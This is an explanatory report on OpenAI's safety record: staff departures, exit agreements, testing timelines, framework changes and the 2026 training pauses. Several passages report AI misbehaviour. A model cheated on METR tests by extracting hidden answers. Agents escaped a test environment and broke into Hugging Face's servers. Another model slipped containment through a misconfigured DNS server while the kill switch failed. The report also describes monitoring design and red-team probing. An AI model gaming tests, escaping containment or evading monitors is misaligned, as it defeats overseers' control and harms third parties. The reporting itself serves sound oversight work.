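His most quoted sentence was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that being unready in 2024 was different from being on course to be unready when it mattered. In the same post he warned that companies may cut corners on safety because they assume their rivals will and cannot check. He said this was not about OpenAI in particular. He still recommended working there, especially on safety and security, and wrote that he was excited to see the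 company "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes".

Unlike Leike, Brundage did not complain about the company's priorities or a shortage of compute. Leike's Superalignment team needed chips to run experiments on large models, while Brundage's AGI Readiness team did policy research and needed freedom to publish and access to decision-makers.

OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness as Brundage left. The economic research group, until recently part of the team, moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members went to various teams, and Brundage worked with Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. Brundage did not give the break-up as a reason for leaving, and it is unclear whether OpenAI decided on it before or after he resigned. Redistributing staff may be sensible when a team loses its leader, but Campbell's experience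 shows that some of the team's work had no place elsewhere in the company.

Brundage may have had tactical reasons to be polite. If he thought OpenAI's leaders were still open to persuasion, criticizing them harshly as he left could have made them less willing to listen and discouraged safety-minded people from joining. He was more critical in March 2025, when he accused the company of rewriting the history of its cautious release of GPT-2, an early language model. It is therefore plausible that he held back some criticism in October 2024, but the reasons he gave for leaving were still different from Leike's.

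### Exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which for many of them was worth more than their salary. Employees normally keep equity once it has vested, meaning that they have worked long enough to earn it. But OpenAI's exit documents gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release that included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and anyone who refused could lose their vested equity. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so former staff also worried that the company might not let them into the occasional sales where they could turn equity into cash.

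Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to lose equity that The New York Times put at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. He shared details with Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who revealed the terms in May 2024, just after Leike resigned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading that part, but his signature makes it harder to blame the clause on a careless human resources department.

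Later that month OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork. It also released former employees from the clause, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

The dispute over confidentiality continued on 1 August, when the US senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, about "illegally restrictive" non-disclosure agreements. He asked for copies of any revised agreements, and for the number of times since 2023 that employees had asked the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The second request matters because government investigators learn little from employees who must first ask their employer's permission to talk.

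The clause discouraged criticism from people who left before the end of May 2024, so their silence, or a warm farewell, is weak evidence that they were content. It had the most effect on people with moderate complaints, because someone who thought OpenAI was slightly too hasty was less likely to give up a fortune to say so than someone who thought it was endangering humanity. The early public record should therefore contain too few critics, and too high a proportion of severe ones among those who spoke.

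Schulman, Brundage, Weng, Adler and Campbell all left after OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement clause. Most of their statements were mild, and that mildness is better evidence of what they thought than it would have been in March 2024.

### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories signed anonymously, including four who still worked there.

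The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and risks of their systems but have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight and only weak obligations to tell governments what they know. Employees are among the few people who could tell the public, but whistleblower laws gave them little help because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. At the time, releasing a model after too little testing might well have been legal.

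They asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they had already earned. Companies would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff discuss risks openly as long as they protected trade secrets. If those channels failed, companies would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public.

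OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle by dropping its non-disparagement clause. The last principle is the hardest for any company to accept, because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed. A mistaken or resentful employee could then expose confidential information and claim protection. Without this principle, however, a company can run an anonymous hotline, ignore the reports, and rely on confidentiality agreements to keep the matter private. The signatories tried to limit the risk by asking staff to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

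### How unusual were the departures?

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. About 14 had left, which fits Goldman's description of "nearly half", though some later retellings changed this to more than half. Goldman named ten of those who left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman.

The numbers are one former employee's estimate. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he needed friends inside the company to keep his count current, and he had to decide who worked on "AGI safety". OpenAI's statement to Goldman defended its safety record but did not give a different figure.

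As a comparison, suppose that each of 30 people has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year. This rate is an assumption, not OpenAI's actual turnover. On average 4 or 5 people would leave. If each decision were independent of the others, the chance of at least 14 departures would be

P(X ≥ 14) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85³⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 30,

which is about 0.00004, or 4 in 100,000. Kokotajlo was describing the first eight months of 2024 rather than a full year, and over eight months the same annual rate gives only about 4 in 10 million. With turnover of 25% a year, the chance over a full year rises to about 1 in 120. Ordinary turnover is therefore a poor explanation, even at a company where people change jobs often.

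But the departures were not independent. The researchers shared managers, went through the same board crisis and, in many cases, belonged to a team that OpenAI abolished in May. When a respected leader leaves, colleagues have another reason to leave, and rival labs know whom to recruit. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of leaving in a normal year, but one year in ten an upheaval raises everyone's chance to 60%. Average turnover is still 15% a year, yet at least 14 of the 30 would leave in almost one year in ten. The tiny probability in the independent case is therefore mainly evidence that the 14 decisions were connected.

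A shift towards products could have caused this cluster of departures, but so could a power struggle, a reorganisation or a rival's job offers. Kokotajlo thought people were "sort of individually giving up" as the company became more commercial, though he acknowledged that he could not speak for all of them. Schulman, who is on Goldman's list, gave a different reason. A better test would compare AGI safety researchers with OpenAI's other researchers over the same months. If both groups left at similar rates, the cause was probably something affecting the whole company. Murati and McGrew, who were not safety specialists, both announced their departures in September 2024, but two executives are too few for that comparison.

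The count also covers only one kind of safety work. By November 2024 Weng's Safety Systems team, which worked on the safety of OpenAI's models and products, had more than 80 people. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people worked on safety there, according to KTVU. OpenAI could have been losing specialists in future AGI risks while hiring more people to protect current products. Whether that was neglect depends on how serious the future risks are. Goldman noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered those risks overhyped. If they are right, OpenAI lost less than Kokotajlo believed. But Goldman also pointed out that AGI safety researchers had devised some of the most effective ways of controlling existing models.

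### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded and enriching themselves. At the trial in the spring of 2026, witnesses testified under oath about some of the safety complaints, but only as part of that dispute. According to Fortune (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the parties, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

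Musk's lawyers called Campbell to testify on 7 May. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her time there. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's reinstatement lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She described the closing of the AGI Readiness and Superalignment teams and said it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without that kind of work. The newspaper dates both closures to the end of 2024, but OpenAI had disbanded Superalignment in May of that year.

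OpenAI's lawyers asked her in cross-examination about the money and computing power behind AI development, such as the compute OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She conceded only that commercial AI products needed such computing power, and said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer is hard to reconcile with the history of the Superalignment team, whose own plan called for vast amounts of compute. In Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman argues that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Even if he is right about the need to raise the money, that doesn't settle how much of it safety researchers should have received.

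Campbell also helped OpenAI in other ways. She said that Musk's own company, xAI, likely had an inferior approach to safety, according to a Business Insider report reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. She also said she had supported Altman's return in 2023 because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk, when asked, agreed that operating for profit created "some safety risk" for an AI company and that xAI had the same problem. Campbell had not worked at xAI, so her comparison is an informed outsider's opinion. Musk's answer is more persuasive because he was speaking against his own interest, but he was agreeing with a general principle and did not describe anything xAI had done.

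Murati gave the most specific testimony about safety procedures. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her sworn testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and that he was not telling the truth. McCauley, a former director, also accused him of misleading people about whether GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, needed an internal safety review. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and attributed the conflict to misunderstandings.

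If Murati is right, the episode bears on both explanations. A leader misstating what the lawyers decided is a governance problem, but it would also have gotten a product past a safety check. Toner, another former director, connected the two when she testified that ChatGPT's safety had not been the board's main worry, but that Altman's relationships with investors had made its concerns about him worse.

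Kolter testified for OpenAI that, in his experience, the company had not put profit ahead of safety. He joined the board in August 2024, after the board crisis and the end of Superalignment, so he was not on the board during the events that Murati, McCauley and Toner described. Musk's side had called the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a paid expert. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him saying that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage". He gave this as a reason to fear the race between companies, which would include xAI as much as OpenAI.

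On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or whether Musk had acted improperly by hiring away OpenAI's staff for a rival business, as OpenAI argued in its defence.

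The verdict therefore neither vindicates OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams nor discredits Campbell or Murati. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult because whether Musk sued in time was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. To revive the case, Musk would first have to overcome the finding that he had waited too long, whatever the evidence about safety.

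## Shorter safety testing before OpenAI's launches

Murati's testimony concerned a model that allegedly did not go through a safety check at all. A more common complaint about OpenAI is that it ran the checks but gave testers too little time. Insiders described about a week of dangerous-capability testing for GPT-4o in May 2024 and, by April 2025, only days for some newer models. These figures mean little unless we know which tests they cover, and a shorter period may do no harm if the tests have become faster.

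### How a fixed launch date squeezes testing

Suppose a lab sets a launch date and expects a near-final model six weeks before it. Testers plan to spend one week on automated tests, four weeks working with human experts and one week on review by the committee that advises on the launch. Training then finishes four weeks late. Managers keep the date because they have booked an event and told customers, so the testers have two weeks for six weeks of work.

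Testers who have less time will probably keep the automated tests, which they can rerun quickly on a new version. Tests that involve people are the hardest to fit into a shorter schedule. For example, to find out whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work, testers must recruit the novices, train the supervisors and wait for the experiments to finish. With two weeks left, they can shrink the study, drop it, or run it early on an unfinished version of the model.

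Testing an unfinished version of a model is often reasonable. If that version falls far short of the threshold for dangerous capabilities, a few more weeks of training are unlikely to take the final model past it. The risk is greater when the early version is already close to the threshold, or when the last stages of training add new skills.

Outside testers depend on the lab for access, so they can get an unfinished model and very little time to test it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, received an earlier, unfinished version of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025.

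The committee's review comes last, so if a result looks worrying two days before launch, the committee can ask for more tests only by recommending a delay. This gives everyone involved a reason to read an ambiguous result as harmless. The written report may not come out until after the launch, as happened when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card.

### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported, citing three anonymous sources, that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Testers completed the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a party for the product, which one source complained was planned "prior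 to knowing if it was safe to launch".

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the Post a more detailed account. He realised in April that time would be tight, and agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

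He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, internally and externally, and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. It had also committed to allowing more time in future.

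Both sides agree that the tests took a week and were rushed, but they disagree about whether a week was enough. Even the critics had expected GPT-4o to pass, and many were dismayed mainly because OpenAI seemed to treat its new procedure as an afterthought. The fallback plan partly addresses their criticism, because a bad result could change which model OpenAI launched without moving the date. But the plan would have worked only if testers could recognise a serious problem within the week and the advisory group had time to act on it.

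GPT-4o may not have been the first rushed launch. Saunders, the Superalignment researcher who resigned in February 2024, said in a podcast interview that he noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so he must have been describing earlier work.

### The allegation about Google

The Post's sources did not explain why OpenAI's leaders chose that date, but families suing OpenAI over suicides they blame on ChatGPT allege that the company was responding to Google. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the first of these families, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, accused Altman of moving up the deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". According to PPC Land, the parents allege that he moved the launch to 13 May 2024, one day before Google launched a competing Gemini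 model. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* describes further complaints, filed in November 2025, alleging that Altman acted after learning of Google's plans. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), lawyers for another family allege that he personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into one week.

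These are allegations, and OpenAI and Altman filed a general denial in the Raine case, according to Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a defence that concerns the cause of the death, not the launch date. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

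The dates fit the families' account, but companies often time announcements to upstage one another, and this shortens testing only if they bring the launch forward. Internal messages or an earlier launch plan could show whether OpenAI did so. Some of the lawyers' other evidence comes from the Post. The Carrier complaint repeats an anonymous source's remark to the Post about the after-party, so it does not independently confirm the Post's account. The Post also did not report that OpenAI had planned months of testing.

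Even if Altman did move the launch date, the shortened week of testing may have had little to do with the deaths. The tests that the Post described check whether a model would help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, not how it treats someone in distress. The Carrier family's own lawyers say that ChatGPT kept replying appropriately during 2024 and that later updates made it dangerous. The allegation is still important to the question of product pressure. If it is true, Altman reduced the time OpenAI's testers had because of a rival's schedule.

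### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a much wider cut in testing times. OpenAI had reduced the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper's eight sources also described fewer resources and less thorough tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this reckless and said OpenAI should now be more cautious.

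| Model | What the time covers | Time reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Safety testing | Six months | Financial Times, via City AM |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Dangerous-capability tests | One week | Washington Post, via Sun Journal |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR's access to an earlier checkpoint | One week | METR |
| Models in spring 2025 | Tests by staff and other groups | Days | Financial Times, via *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* |
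| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR's access | Four weeks | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR's access | Not stated | METR (2026) |

Going from six months to a week is a cut of about 96%, but the two periods may not cover the same work. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference page, traces the GPT-4 figure to OpenAI's system card. If those months ran from the end of training to the launch, they left time to fix faults and retest the model, while the week for GPT-4o covered a single round of tests. GPT-4 was also a bigger step than GPT-4o. OpenAI can now improve a model without a major new training run, and a smaller change may need less testing. But even a smaller change can add dangerous skills, so testers can't assume it is safe.

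METR had four weeks with GPT-5, compared with one week for GPT-4.5 six months earlier, so the time has not fallen steadily. These figures cover only one evaluator's access, and OpenAI's own testers may have had more or less time.

Stated testing periods are hard to find for 2026. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes the versions of the model it received but not how long it had them. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists new safeguards, including alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, but does not give the length of the tests. A few public dates give a rough idea. According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was slowing Astra's development by 7 August because it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September,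 that the model had reached that level, and it released Astra two days later. OpenAI therefore spent more than three weeks gathering evidence on the most serious risk after its first warning, although it may not have been testing the whole time.

OpenAI kept revising the system card after the launch. On 22 September it corrected some of Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. It might have caught the mistake with more time before the launch, but judging companies by their published corrections would favour those that hide their errors.

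### What automated tests can replace

When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the Preparedness Framework, which the company had updated four days after the report. OpenAI argued in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that automated tests could keep up with its faster launches.

Computers can do a lot of this work well. They can ask a model thousands of questions about biology, check whether it breaks into a simulated network, and attack its safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI used AI attackers that adjusted their strategy over several turns based on the model's answers, and it counted the defence as successful only if the model resisted every attempt. Human testers could not repeat such a test at that scale for every new version.

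Automated tests are much weaker at showing what would happen in the real world. They measure proxies, such as whether a model can answer questions about a laboratory procedure, and OpenAI decides in advance which score suggests danger. A high score does not prove that a novice could carry out the procedure with the model's help. Finding that out may take a laboratory study, and faster software would not shorten the time cells take to grow.

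OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accepts part of this point. It says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but that a model that passes them does not necessarily have that ability. So a week may be enough to clear a model that does badly on automated tests that are easier than the real task, and this may well have been the case for GPT-4o. Once models do well on those tests, OpenAI needs evidence from people, which takes longer to gather. The case for short testing therefore gets weaker as models improve, which supports the tester who wanted more caution.

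OpenAI sometimes avoids this delay by treating a model as dangerous when it cannot rule the danger out. This is a sensible way to save time on measurement, but it makes the safeguards more important, and testers need time to try to break them.

Some technical tests are also slow even without laboratory work. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. According to OpenAI, this took so many resources that it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. The review alone took several weeks.

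People also have to check what automated scores mean. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it excluded those attempts. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

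More time with the finished model would not solve every problem either. METR warned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from monitors. It argued that evaluators could not check for this in a traditional pre-release test because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot the company started in November 2026, which brings METR and three other organisations on site. If the pilot gives them access during development, they will depend less on the last few weeks before a launch.

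A lab can also shorten testing by covering fewer risks. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying that its risks did not meet the definition of severe harm and were better handled through usage rules and investigations. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this change, which made tests for disinformation voluntary.

### The rival-release clause

Critics also objected to a clause in the updated framework that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It applies when the rival's system has High or Critical ability in one of the framework's tracked areas, and OpenAI can adjust only the safeguards for that area. OpenAI sets these conditions:

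- It must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened.
- It must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards do less good once the same help is available elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a weapon, blocking the same explanation in ChatGPT mostly inconveniences legitimate researchers. This argument is fair when the two models offer the same help to the same people, but weaker when ChatGPT is easier to use or reaches many more people, because removing its safeguards could then add a lot of risk.

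The last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful developer, but it does not set a fixed minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 40%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 41% if it met the other conditions. If another developer then released a model that blocked 20%, the minimum would fall again. The condition about overall risk should stop large reductions, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself, and each careless release raises the baseline risk against which it judges the next change.

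The clause is rare written evidence that rivals' conduct can affect a lab's own safeguards. Most evidence for the competition explanation comes from former employees or from theories about races, and companies can dispute both. OpenAI itself wrote that a rival's carelessness could lead it to lower its own requirements, and said that the last condition was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Anthropic has a comparable rule about risks that other developers already pose.

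OpenAI may never use the permission this clause gives it, and the public acknowledgement should make any use visible. But OpenAI also considers rivals routinely, because the Safety Advisory Group must take account of the risk from other companies' models, and the safeguards on them, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require a special announcement for this. The clause also does not cover testing time, so OpenAI could, without invoking it, give testers a week less because a rival was about to launch.

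OpenAI may change the clause. In August 2026, the month it paused some of its training, it said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It has since proposed that labs agree on shared thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing those thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

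## OpenAI's safety reorganisations and training pause in 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff while it was rewriting the safety framework they apply. Between February and August 2026, it closed one team, moved its safety staff under a research executive and divided the Preparedness team's work among senior staff. But it also stopped training its most advanced models twice that year and cancelled the release of a new model, which suggests that it did not always put products first.

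### Mission Alignment and the July merger

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became the company's "chief futurist".

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* misleadingly calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. According to Platformer, OpenAI created the team to promote its stated mission of ensuring AGI benefits all of humanity, so closing it probably had little effect on technical alignment research. The team was also small, with seven people compared with the roughly 200 Kolter counted in safety work that May. The closure mattered more for policy work. When OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness in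 October 2024, Brundage had arranged to hand some of its projects to Achiam's team, so any that were still running had now lost the team responsible for them twice in about 16 months.

The July change affected many more people. In a memo to staff, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put Mia Glaese in charge of the safety teams with the new title of vice president of research and safety, The Next Web reported. Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Heidecke's work had included alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Chen wrote that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

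It is unclear whether Heidecke left because of the merger. The Next Web places the departure after the restructuring in one passage and before it in another, and quotes no explanation from Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists several colleagues who left around the same time: Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Achiam, who had been chief futurist for only about six months. It also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization".

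But OpenAI's commercial leaders were leaving too. The company lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and the head of its applications business in the same summer, and Business Insider counted 12 executive departures by August. Anonymous sources told Axios that strategy was behind the changes, and that Greg Brockman was building a team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. The safety exits could therefore have been part of a general clear-out before OpenAI sold shares to the public, which makes them weaker evidence that the company was singling out safety. They would still do harm, since OpenAI had to replace the people who knew how its safety work was done.

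### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI gave responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, a change it called streamlining.

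An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web added the denial to its article and acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

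The two accounts disagree over whether the people who remain still make up a team, but they agree on more than the denial suggests. In both, different people are in charge of different risks, and The Next Web says this arrangement is not in dispute. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, had moved to work on the implications of AI that can improve itself, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

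A full-time head of Preparedness can compare results across all the tracked risks, notice when one group uses a lower standard than another, and move testers to whichever risk is growing fastest. Jain could do this too, but she also has to run the rest of OpenAI's safety work. The Next Web's claim that no single team now has the whole picture may be too strong, because the Safety Advisory Group still reviews findings in every area. However, the group depends on what testers send it. If nobody below it compares the results, its members have to spot inconsistencies themselves, possibly a few days before a launch.

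The evidence for product pressure here is circumstantial. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora. Nothing public shows that he considered Preparedness a side quest. Leike told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products, as he had said when he resigned. He had left two years earlier, so he was judging the change from outside.

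The timing is also mixed evidence. OpenAI reportedly broke up the team shortly after a serious security incident, when its work looked most necessary. Yet within about a week of the reported break-up, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, the kind of warning the team existed to produce. Either the process survived the change, or the old team had already done most of the work. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision.

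### The August pause

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said on a podcast on 28 July that OpenAI might need to pace AI development, according to Park of the news site Forkast. The warning about Astra came ten days later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

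On 18 August OpenAI said that right after the Hugging Face incident it had halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Many of those tasks now involve writing code or using tools, so a model can do damage during training, long before customers have access to it. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while researchers trained smaller models to check their behaviour and test the safeguards.

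A "significant number" of other research jobs were also still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment jobs. This is a small example of safety researchers getting scarce computing resources first. Three years earlier, by their own account, the Superalignment researchers had been working mostly on the company's oldest cluster.

The new monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it processes or produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine what the model did, including any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the run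 if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, equivalent to about 200 extra chips for every 1,000 running the model, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this overhead. OpenAI is therefore spending its own money on safety, though the total is unknown.

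Fortune (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of AI development over safety concerns. The pause is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of former employees' complaint, that speed always takes priority over safety. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figures, but a company competing with other labs has little reason to claim delays that did not happen.

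The pause is limited evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because a lab that cared only about money might also have paused. Ignoring the warning would have meant openly breaking its own framework. OpenAI slowed Astra without stopping all work on it, and by 18 August some Astra training was running under the stricter rules, which may satisfy the framework if those rules count as matching safeguards. The company also had ordinary business reasons to be careful. Its models had attacked another firm, it was preparing to sell shares, and 42 state attorneys general were already investigating it over other matters.

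The delay to the product was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not race ahead in the meantime. It disclosed at about the same time that it had also paused some training for several weeks, Fortune (2026) reported.

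### A second pause and a cancelled release

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model working on a search task got out of a restricted training environment that was supposed to have no access to the live internet. It found a misconfigured DNS server, a machine that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal runs of its most advanced models, this time for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

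The August monitoring system, to which OpenAI had devoted compute, flagged the behaviour in under 15 minutes, within the 30-minute target, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If the alert counted as one of the most serious, staff should have paused the run within half an hour. OpenAI acknowledged that both the network restrictions and the mechanism for stopping runs automatically had failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes the second of these as a failed kill switch.

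Eight days after the escape, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This decision matters more than a training pause for judging product pressure, because OpenAI gave up a model it could have sold. But customers already had GPT-6 Astra, released less than four weeks earlier, so OpenAI probably lost less than it would have by cancelling that model.

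During the suspension, OpenAI set its own AI agents to attack the training systems. The agents tried to break out of isolated environments, reach services they had no permission to use and pass messages to agents they were supposed to be separated from. Some used internal services to reach outside resources, and the company said it had fixed the faults they exposed. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published by OpenAI on 23 October, describes the new arrangements. They centre on an offline copy of web content, which models can use to practise searching and browsing without touching the real internet. OpenAI also made continuous security testing a condition for authorising a new training run.

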